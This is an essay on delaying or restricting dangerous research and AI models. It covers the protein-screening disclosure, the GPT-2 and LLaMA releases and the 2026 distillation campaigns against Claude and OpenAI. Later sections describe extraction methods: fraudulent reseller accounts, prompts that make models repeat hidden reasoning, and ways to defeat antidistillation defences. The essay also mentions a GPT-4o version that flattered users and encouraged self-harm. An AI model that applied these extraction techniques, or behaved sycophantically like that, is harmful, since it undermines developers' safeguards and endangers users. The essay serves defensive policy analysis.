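The researchers copied the software industry's procedure for handling a previously unknown flaw. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), they worked in confidence for ten months with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and did not go public until the screening companies had widely adopted the fixes. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes their rule of thumb for deciding whom to tell, which was that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment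 within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. Secrecy would not have kept the flaw from such people, and some of them could help.

After the repairs, the screening tools detected on average 97 percent of the redesigned proteins that computer analysis had rated more likely to still work like the originals. Wittmann and colleagues reported this in a preprint that Microsoft dates to December 2024, and the full paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The restricted stage had lasted about 14 months by the time of the preprint and almost two years by the time of the full paper, whereas the React team kept its flaw secret for four days.

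Those 14 months gave defenders a head start, because the companies installed the fix before most people heard of the weakness. But the design tools were public the whole time. Someone else could have made the same discovery in early 2024, and a company whose software had missed an order would have had no reason to notice.

The repaired tools still missed an average of about 3 percent of the proteins rated more likely to work. Some tools may have missed more, and the figure excludes the designs that the analysis rated less likely to work. Nobody made any of the proteins in a laboratory, so it is unknown how many are working toxins. Screening software also has nothing to compare with a harmful protein that resembles no known one. An expert quoted by Britain's Science Media Centre called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge.

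A larger gap is that a repair protects only the companies that screen orders, and a buyer who finds a company that doesn't has no need to disguise anything. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) describes adoption of screening as still limited, with cost as a major barrier.

### Sharing the data with some people

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because the description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, because he did not want criminals to be able to reproduce it. The bird flu board faced the same conflict in 2012 and found no way to satisfy both sides. This time the researchers set up a way to do so with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

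IBBIS holds the data and code in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software itself. Scientists who want access must say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material to everyone once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed such an arrangement.

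IBBIS cannot stop an approved person from passing the files on, or keep the method from people skilled enough to rediscover it with public tools. In practice, the scheme withholds the finished files from people who could run the software but could not have built it. This protects less than secrecy would, but it can last for years, and there is less pressure to end it because legitimate researchers can still get the material.

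### When publication favours defence

The software procedure suited the protein study much better than it would have suited the bird flu papers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* offers a framework that helps explain why. In it, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compared how useful a publication is to attackers with how useful it is to defenders. They wrote it during the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed ideas from software security.

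Most of the danger from a publication comes from people who can apply its idea but would not have had it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". People who could make the discovery themselves gain little, and so do people who cannot follow the paper. Who falls in the zone depends on what a team publishes, because a bare insight is useful mainly to experts, while finished code also helps amateurs.

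Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, if more people then start work on a solution, if a solution exists, and if defenders can get it to everyone who needs it. Disclosures of software flaws usually meet all these conditions, because a patch removes the flaw completely and automatic updates can install the patch on millions of machines.

In other fields, publishing helps defenders less. Researchers still have no vaccine for HIV, and knowing how to make a virus like that helps an attacker far more than a doctor. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand. The design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

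In 2012, the bird flu papers resembled the HIV case, since even the board's majority expected them to lead only to better monitoring and planning. The protein study was about biology, but the weakness was in software, and only the companies that sell DNA and their suppliers needed the repair. So how long to hold back a paper should depend less on its subject than on whether somebody can finish and distribute a defence during the delay.

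Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI research would usually pass this test. Much misuse of AI exploits ordinary habits that are hard to change. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in voices they recognise. Software that detects fake voices might have to listen to everyone's calls, and forgers can train their own systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of openness, so even research that harms security might be worth publishing.

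That conclusion depends on the kind of misuse. The examples in 2020 were fake news and fake voices, which nobody can patch. A model that finds software flaws is different because defenders can repair those flaws.

Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do, because otherwise each group can excuse itself by pointing to the others. This is a sensible way to set a norm, but a delay still gains less time if a rival publishes.

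### Skills that papers do not pass on

Even a complete paper leaves out much of what a person needs to repeat an experiment. Experienced biologists know how to keep a sample free of contamination, and can tell by looking at a dish whether its cells are healthy. They normally pick up this tacit knowledge by practising beside someone who has it. If it is as important as many biologists think, an attacker who gets hold of a secret paper within hours may still need months of lab work.

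AI models might shorten those months by answering a beginner's questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous biology questions turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

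The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe materials. They received training only in safety and in how to use AI models. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

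| Result | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people completed the three core tasks with AI and five did so without it, which is no meaningful difference on the main measure. The AI group did better at growing cells, though among all participants the gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

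So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into capable virologists in eight weeks, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that the models made no difference.

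The trial had other limits. A real attempt would be harder, because the participants did not have to find a laboratory or buy materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks. The trial also tested only beginners. Someone with a biology degree can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so might gain more from the same model.

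### Whether better models will remove the barrier

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Official judgements in this field have gone out of date quickly before. In April 2025 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that AI tools could not design a working virus from scratch. By September, as *ADAPT* (2026) recounts, researchers had published the first working AI-generated genomes, for viruses that infect bacteria. However, these genomes stayed close to natural ones, and designing a genome is different from having the laboratory skill to make a virus.

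The details of the trial support the objection more than its headline result does. More than half of the participants who had only the internet managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so people can evidently learn some tacit knowledge from videos. Participants found joining pieces of DNA much harder, and there the AI models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. These errors didn't involve manual skill. Newer models should make fewer of them, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems had already reduced them.

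Some of the barrier may last longer, because better text answers don't improve manual skill. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and the AI group's confidence that the models were useful fell over the weeks. But AI could get around this by watching a beginner through a camera and guiding them, or by directing laboratory robots. The trial tested neither.

If the barrier does fall, holding back a dangerous paper becomes more important. Suppose a beginner needs a year of practice to use a paper, and its authors delay it by six months. Defenders then have 18 months from the day the paper could have come out. If AI cuts the practice to a month, defenders have seven months, and six of those come from the delay.

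## Early limits on access to GPT-2 and LLaMA

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote during the debate over GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not release in full until November. In 2023, Meta tried to limit its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Anyone can now download far more capable models. Because both episodes are over, it is possible to check what the developers gained by waiting.

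### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Given an opening line on a familiar subject, it produced a reasonable continuation about half the time. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and fake or abusive social media posts.

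In February 2019, OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth of the full size, with no timetable for releasing larger ones. It promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it announced a plan to release the larger versions one at a time.

| 2019 | Model released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of GPT-2's writing and a first detection tool; partners get the two larger models |
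| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detection tool |

Four research organisations studied the unreleased model. In a Cornell University survey, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the model alone would probably have done worse. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after the model had further training.

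Detection was the closest thing to a defence, but it was not accurate enough. In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 percent of the time. By November its detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output. This gap matters more because most text online in 2019 was written by people. Suppose that 100 articles out of 10,000 are machine-written, and that a detector is right about 95 percent of articles of either kind. It catches 95 of the 100, but it also wrongly flags 495 human-written articles, so about five in six of the articles it flags are false positives. A detector that is right 99.9 percent of the time wrongly flags only about ten.

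### A copy for $50,000

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Neither had worked on language models before. OpenAI had not released the training data, so they collected similar web pages by following links from the forum Reddit, as OpenAI had done. *OpenGPT-2* put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. On most test texts their model predicted the next word about as well as the original.

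Google gave the students the computing power, and they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover's developers had withheld their own largest models in May, but their code still made it easier to build another developer's model. When a developer withholds only the weights, others can still use everything else it has released, including the code.

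Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy of GPT-2 because they thought many others could do the same, and because language models were then the best tool for recognising machine-written text. They were right about the first point. OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 since February, and NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Most of the groups kept their copies private, but one public copy was enough to end the restricted stage at least two months before OpenAI released the original.

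### What the nine months achieved

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was providing one. The staged release worked well as an example. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided not to release a large model of its own, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a mid-sized version of its text generator. OpenAI's sharing agreement gave other developers a document to copy. The partners also seem to have kept the full model private, since OpenAI reported in August that nobody had yet publicly released a model that size.

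The results of one stage also informed the next, as OpenAI had intended. Cornell researchers asked readers to give credibility scores out of 10 to text from three sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more inclined to release it.

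The same scores suggest that the last stage protected very little. From August anyone could download OpenAI's 774-million-parameter model, which readers found almost as convincing as the one it was still withholding. After the students published their copy, withholding the original could not have kept the capability from anyone who wanted it. By November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it had kept to its plan so that there would be a test case of a complete staged release.

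OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The delay may have prevented harm, or there may have been little harm to prevent. I think the second explanation is more likely, because the students' copy and the 774-million-parameter model had been public for at least two months. But OpenAI admitted that it could not see what people did with a model on their own computers, so it could have missed some misuse.

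The staged release of GPT-2 was worthwhile as a rehearsal, and it gave about six months of protection against people who could not train such a model themselves, which included ordinary spammers but not governments. Little came of those months because the intended defence was not ready by the end of them, and OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", which seems fair.

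The delay could not have lasted long even without the two students. By May 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had published instructions that anyone could use to train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

### LLaMA leaks after a week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Few academics could afford to train models like these, and Meta wanted more of them to study problems such as bias and false statements. According to *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta would decide on each application separately and forbid commercial use, partly to prevent misuse. Approved applicants could download the weights.

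On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for access, somebody posted LLaMA's weights on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The post used BitTorrent, in which downloaders share pieces of a file with each other, so there was no central copy to delete. In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. Meta had a copy removed from the code-hosting site GitHub, but people who had already downloaded the weights still had them.

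A leak of LLaMA was likely because so many people had access. Meta later counted more than 100,000 requests for access, though it did not say how many it had approved. Suppose each approved person has a one in 1,000 chance of passing the model on, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent. With 1,000 it is 63 percent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 percent. Better vetting lowers the risk from each person, but the number of people matters just as much. OpenAI, by contrast, had given the full GPT-2 to a handful of partners.

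Weights are of little use to people who cannot run them, but this obstacle disappeared almost as fast. Willison recorded the progress in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On 12 March a developer released a simple tool for running LLaMA on a personal computer. On 13 March another developer had LLaMA working on a phone, at 26 seconds per token (a word or part of a word). The next day someone reported one second per token on an older phone.

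From 3 March, anyone willing to ignore the licence could use the leaked LLaMA model for any purpose, while a company that respected it could not build a commercial product on the model, even one to protect its customers. A leak can therefore end the defenders' head start, and it may also put attackers ahead for a while if defenders obey the rules and attackers don't.

### Alpaca and the price of imitation

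LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions, so it made a poor chatbot. On 13 March, ten days after the leak, researchers at Stanford University presented a version that could follow instructions. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how they made it by distillation for less than $600.

They began with 175 human-written instructions, each with an answer. They showed examples of these to text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, and asked it to produce more. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500 in OpenAI fees. They then trained the smallest LLaMA model to give similar answers, which took three hours on eight specialised chips and cost less than $100.

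Five of the students compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in a blind test. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who warned that their test was small. It also covered only single, everyday requests. Alpaca still often made things up. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which had lost that status in 1974. The test is good evidence that Alpaca had learned to answer like the OpenAI model, but much weaker evidence that it knew as much or could reason as well.

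The $600 covered only the last step of making Alpaca. Meta had already trained the smallest LLaMA on a trillion tokens, which gave Alpaca most of its knowledge of language and the world. Without a strong model to start from, 52,000 examples would have been far too few. The two kinds of extraction are therefore complementary, since leaked weights provide the general ability and a closed model's answers provide examples of how to use it. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic has since described use the same idea.

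Academics could apply to Meta for LLaMA, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak. Taori and colleagues kept to LLaMA's licence and asked Meta before publishing their own weights. But they released their training recipe and data at once, so anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could train a similar model. They accepted that this would help some people with bad intentions and judged the benefit to research greater, partly because the recipe was so simple that withholding the other materials would achieve little. They later took down their public demonstration because of hosting costs and weak content filters, but this did not affect anyone who had followed the recipe.

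OpenAI's terms forbade using its models to develop competitors, which is one reason Taori and colleagues ruled out commercial use, but the examples still spread.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate letter, 2023). They called the leak regrettable but predictable and complained that Meta seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had tried to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers. The last question was the best, because hosted access would have made the weights much harder to take, although it would also have ruled out some of the research Meta wanted to encourage.

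The senators worried about fraud, malware and harassment. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message from a supposed son asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. But they had little evidence of actual harm. Three months after the leak, they could point only to automated conversations on Tinder and Alpaca's unreliable demonstration. They conceded that open models help researchers find and fix weaknesses, and that without them a few companies might dominate the field.

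Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science. On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, free for research and for most businesses. This time it published an acceptable use policy and a developer guide, and described how staff and outside testers had looked for dangerous behaviour. Meta (2023) argued that openness was safer because many people could test the models and fix problems quickly.

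That argument applies better to learning about a model than to repairing it. Thousands of users may well find a weakness sooner than one company's staff would. But even after Meta fixes it in the next version, people can keep using the old one.

### Why nobody can recall leaked weights

Outsiders took about six months to produce a public copy of GPT-2 and seven days to get LLaMA. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 had to find data, computing power and code, and their model only resembled the original. The person who posted LLaMA's weights needed none of these, and everyone who downloaded the file got exactly what Meta had trained. When a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, few groups can rebuild it, so keeping the weights private delays most of them for longer. If the weights leak, those groups can download the same model without paying to train it.

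One leak is enough to defeat limits on access because model weights are a file, and every copy works as well as the original. The developer can make the file harder to find by asking websites to remove it, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, motivated people can still get it if someone has stored it or posted it elsewhere. If Meta had cancelled every approval on 4 March, the existing copies would still have worked.

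While a model stays closed, its developer can close accounts or switch it off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer can also limit how much each customer uses the model, investigate suspicious activity and update the safeguards.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which have since been downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If a similar fault turned up in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not withdraw the copies people already had.

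Withdrawing access to a closed model also has limits. Even if OpenAI had closed the Stanford team's account as soon as it saw Alpaca, the 52,000 answers would still have been public.

Developers of the strongest closed models now usually keep the weights private and give access in stages through their own servers. Some open-weight developers offer a hosted version before releasing the weights, as happened for two weeks with the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

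## Distillation campaigns against Claude and OpenAI's models

Keeping a model's weights private does not stop people from copying it, because anyone who buys access can train another model on its answers. Stanford researchers made Alpaca this way in 2023 with 52,000 answers. In 2026 Anthropic reported a campaign nearly 3,000 times that size, and both Anthropic and OpenAI began protecting more of what their models write.

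### How distillation passes on a skill

In distillation, a "student" model learns from answers supplied by a "teacher" model. The distiller chooses a skill, such as repairing software, and gathers prompts that call for it. Good prompts are hard to get in bulk because they have to be varied, and difficult enough that the teacher does better than the student would. The distiller then sends them to the teacher, stores the answers and discards the poor ones. Poor answers are easy to identify in programming tasks, since a computer can run the code to see whether it works.

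Next, the distiller trains the student to reproduce the stored answers one token at a time. The student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one the teacher wrote. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.7 if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The student therefore learns above all to avoid giving a very low probability to anything the teacher would write. It picks up approaches it would rarely have used, though it may also make more mistakes.

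Many developers then add reinforcement learning. The student attempts each problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works only if some attempts succeed. Suppose the student solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A batch of 64 attempts will contain a correct one less than 1 percent of the time, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. If distillation raises the success rate to one in 100, a batch will contain a correct attempt 47 percent of the time.

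*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning on three sets of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone produced more accurate students than distillation alone in almost every case. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either, although the researchers could test the combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A laboratory that wants the best possible model would therefore probably use the teacher's answers as a starting point and do a lot of training afterwards, which requires its own engineers and computing power.

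The teacher can also help with the reinforcement learning, by writing practice problems or grading the student's attempts. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, one of the Chinese laboratories it accuses, had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria.

### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

Current models usually write out their reasoning before replying, breaking a problem into parts, trying an approach and checking it. Developers of closed models hide most of this text and show customers a summary. The reasoning contains the steps that led to the final answer, which for a mathematics problem may be a single number that teaches a student model very little.

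According to the Chinese journalist 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 percent. This student could still program well, but the two scores alone do not show how much of its ability came from Claude.

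OpenAI ran a similar experiment on cybersecurity. It trained copies of one student model on either exact reasoning or the summaries and final answers that customers can see. The copies trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's findings.

Safeguards pass to the student less easily than capabilities do. Some of a closed model's safeguards are separate software that filters requests and monitors accounts, which training on the model's answers does not copy. The teacher has also learned to refuse dangerous requests, but a student learns this mainly from examples of refusals, and someone collecting programming answers has little reason to include any. Anthropic therefore considers distilled models unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The distiller can still build new ones, so if a distilled model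 lacks safeguards, that is partly because the distiller chose not to add them.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs accessed it through resellers.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Main targets |
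|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly four-fifths | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Programming, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading, and answers to political questions that would satisfy censors |

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could produce. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of slight variations on one narrow request. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

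The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek's small share was still almost three times as many answers as Stanford used for Alpaca, and some of DeepSeek's were grades, which a laboratory can use to improve its model's own attempts.

MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but this shows only how soon extraction can start. Anthropic watched the campaign from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's model, but its February account gives no date for either. The account also leaves unclear how much of the finished model's ability came from the new Claude model and how much from the older one MiniMax had been querying.

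The resellers' accounts gave MiniMax the same access as ordinary customers. The 24-hour figure is therefore weak evidence of whether a rival could reach a model during a restricted stage, when only chosen partners have accounts. The overview of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers a slight indication that one could. Almost all the cases it covers, which Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, involved the company's less powerful models. The exception was a distillation case involving "Claude Fable or Mythos-class models", Anthropic's most powerful. The overview does not specify which model was involved or whether access to it was still restricted at the time.

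By September, Anthropic had counted seven distillation campaigns since February. In the largest, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). If they worked at an even pace over those three months, they matched the 13 million exchanges of MiniMax's whole campaign about every eight days. Collecting answers may therefore take much less time than training a model on them.

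The laboratories had also found new sources of training data. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and the electronics company Xiaomi fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude and trained on its responses. This gave them a large supply of realistic prompts. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information about individuals and companies. Laboratories also bought transcripts from resellers, who had secretly saved their customers' exchanges with American models. Banning a laboratory's own accounts does not stop this trade, because the resellers' customers ask the questions.

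### The July campaign against OpenAI

On 23 July 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that technology could help solve the problem of distillation (*OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, Semafor, 2026). At the time, a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models was about to reach its busiest days. OpenAI published the campaign's timeline in September, and *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives the details.

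| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | First suspicious activity, at a low level |
| 2 to 23 July | The activity gradually increases |
| 24 and 25 July | 4,000 users send 16,000 prompts that fit the pattern of extraction |
| 28 July | The number of suspicious users has reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it has "fully disrupted" the operation |
| August | Outside researchers report a similar weakness to OpenAI |
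| 30 September | OpenAI makes the campaign public |

The operators got the models to repeat their hidden reasoning in text that users could see. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the operators did not break its encryption or get into a database. OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its checks on new ones and fixed the bug the operators had used. It also warned other developers, since their models had the same weakness.

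On the two busiest days, users sent an average of four prompts each, so a limit on individual accounts would have caught almost nobody. The operation lasted up to 27 days after the first activity OpenAI found, but OpenAI may have identified the earliest prompts only afterwards, so it may have reacted sooner than that figure suggests. The counts of prompts and users do not show how much reasoning the operators obtained or whether anyone trained a model on it. Sixteen thousand prompts is less than a third of the number Stanford used for Alpaca, though each successful prompt could yield a long piece of reasoning instead of a short answer.

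OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it did not know whether all the activity was connected. It published no evidence and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. That may be true, since a detailed explanation would help the next group avoid detection, but outsiders cannot verify the accusation. Anthropic did describe its grounds in February, saying that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation and reported no reply.

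### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), that range measures the drop in reasoning tokens that distillers extract.

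One defence prevents people who opened a developer account after 31 August 2026 from editing earlier parts of a conversation with the newest models, which closes off one way of tricking Claude into repeating its reasoning. Anthropic has also trained classifiers, small models that recognise and block extraction attempts. 许 reports that they wrongly block fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. Anthropic sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

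A 90 percent cut, if it lasted, would delay the copy in the earlier example by 270 days. In that example, the company releases its model to everyone on day 90. Outsiders start extraction a day later, spend 30 days collecting answers and 60 days training, and have a copy on day 181. At a tenth of the speed, collection takes 300 days and the copy is ready on day 451. A restricted stage delays the start of copying, and these defences slow copying after general release, so a developer gains more time by using both than by using either alone.

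This calculation probably overstates how well the defences work, because it assumes that distillers need as much data as before and cannot get it elsewhere. Anthropic warns that they can turn to other developers' less protected models. Even if the Alibaba-affiliated operators had managed only 10 percent of their 151 million exchanges, they would still have had about 15 million, nearly as many as the three laboratories in the February account combined. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so its figures would not include a distiller who evaded the classifiers.

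OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI had six AI models attack its systems with a range of extraction methods. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that attempts to recover reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. An automatically written brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), adds that the success rate for attempts on the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

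At those rates, if each of July's 15,000 suspicious users had made one attempt on an earlier request, about 8,100 would have succeeded against the older model and about 30 against the newer one. Real distillers may do better than OpenAI's attack models, especially if they invent a method OpenAI has not thought of, as they did in July.

OpenAI's systems now check for leaked reasoning in the text its models send to outside software. If a customer edits an earlier message, the model can no longer access the reasoning that followed it. OpenAI says it closes thousands of accounts a week for distillation, and in some weeks tens of thousands. It aims to limit how much material distillers can collect and make it more expensive to get.

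This has drawbacks for both companies' customers. Some developers had to rewrite software that used Claude, and a few legitimate users now pay for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake. O'Shei also raises a safety objection. The first sign that an AI agent has gone wrong often appears in its reasoning, so a business that cannot read that reasoning may notice too late to prevent damage. The model's developer can still read it but does not monitor every customer's work.

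### Whether the defences survive further training

Another approach leaves the reasoning visible but makes it bad training material. In antidistillation sampling, the developer changes how the teacher chooses its tokens, favouring those that it estimates will make a student worse. Unfortunately this makes the teacher worse as well. Accepting a 20 percent drop in the teacher's accuracy reduces the student's by about 40 percent, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

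The earlier tests assumed a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues then let the distiller take an obvious extra step before training, which was to delete the repetitive passages that the altered answers often contain. This made the student significantly more accurate without any extra requests to the teacher.

They argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without specifying whom it has to stop. The specification should state how many requests the distiller can make, how many different prompts the distiller has, and what the developer's service allows, such as writing the opening words of the model's reply. Requests and prompts should be counted separately because someone with 5,000 prompts and 20,000 requests can send each prompt four times and keep the best answer, or concentrate on the prompts the model got wrong.

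The campaigns of 2026 went far beyond the usual test of a defence, both in the number of requests and in the prompts available. Libon and colleagues used 5,231 school mathematics problems, the same set as in the original test of antidistillation sampling. The laboratories that Anthropic accuses could send millions of requests, and some had their own users' conversations to use as prompts. A defence that fails against a careful distiller with 5,231 problems is unlikely to hold against these laboratories.

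Javaheri and colleagues found a different weakness in the same defence. Researchers usually measure a student right after distillation, but a serious laboratory would then train it further with reinforcement learning. Javaheri's team applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent, and trained students with half a billion parameters on the teacher's outputs. The defence appeared to work until the team added reinforcement learning. After that, the students from the two weaker settings almost caught up with a student whose teacher had not used the defence, and they did better than a student trained by reinforcement learning alone.

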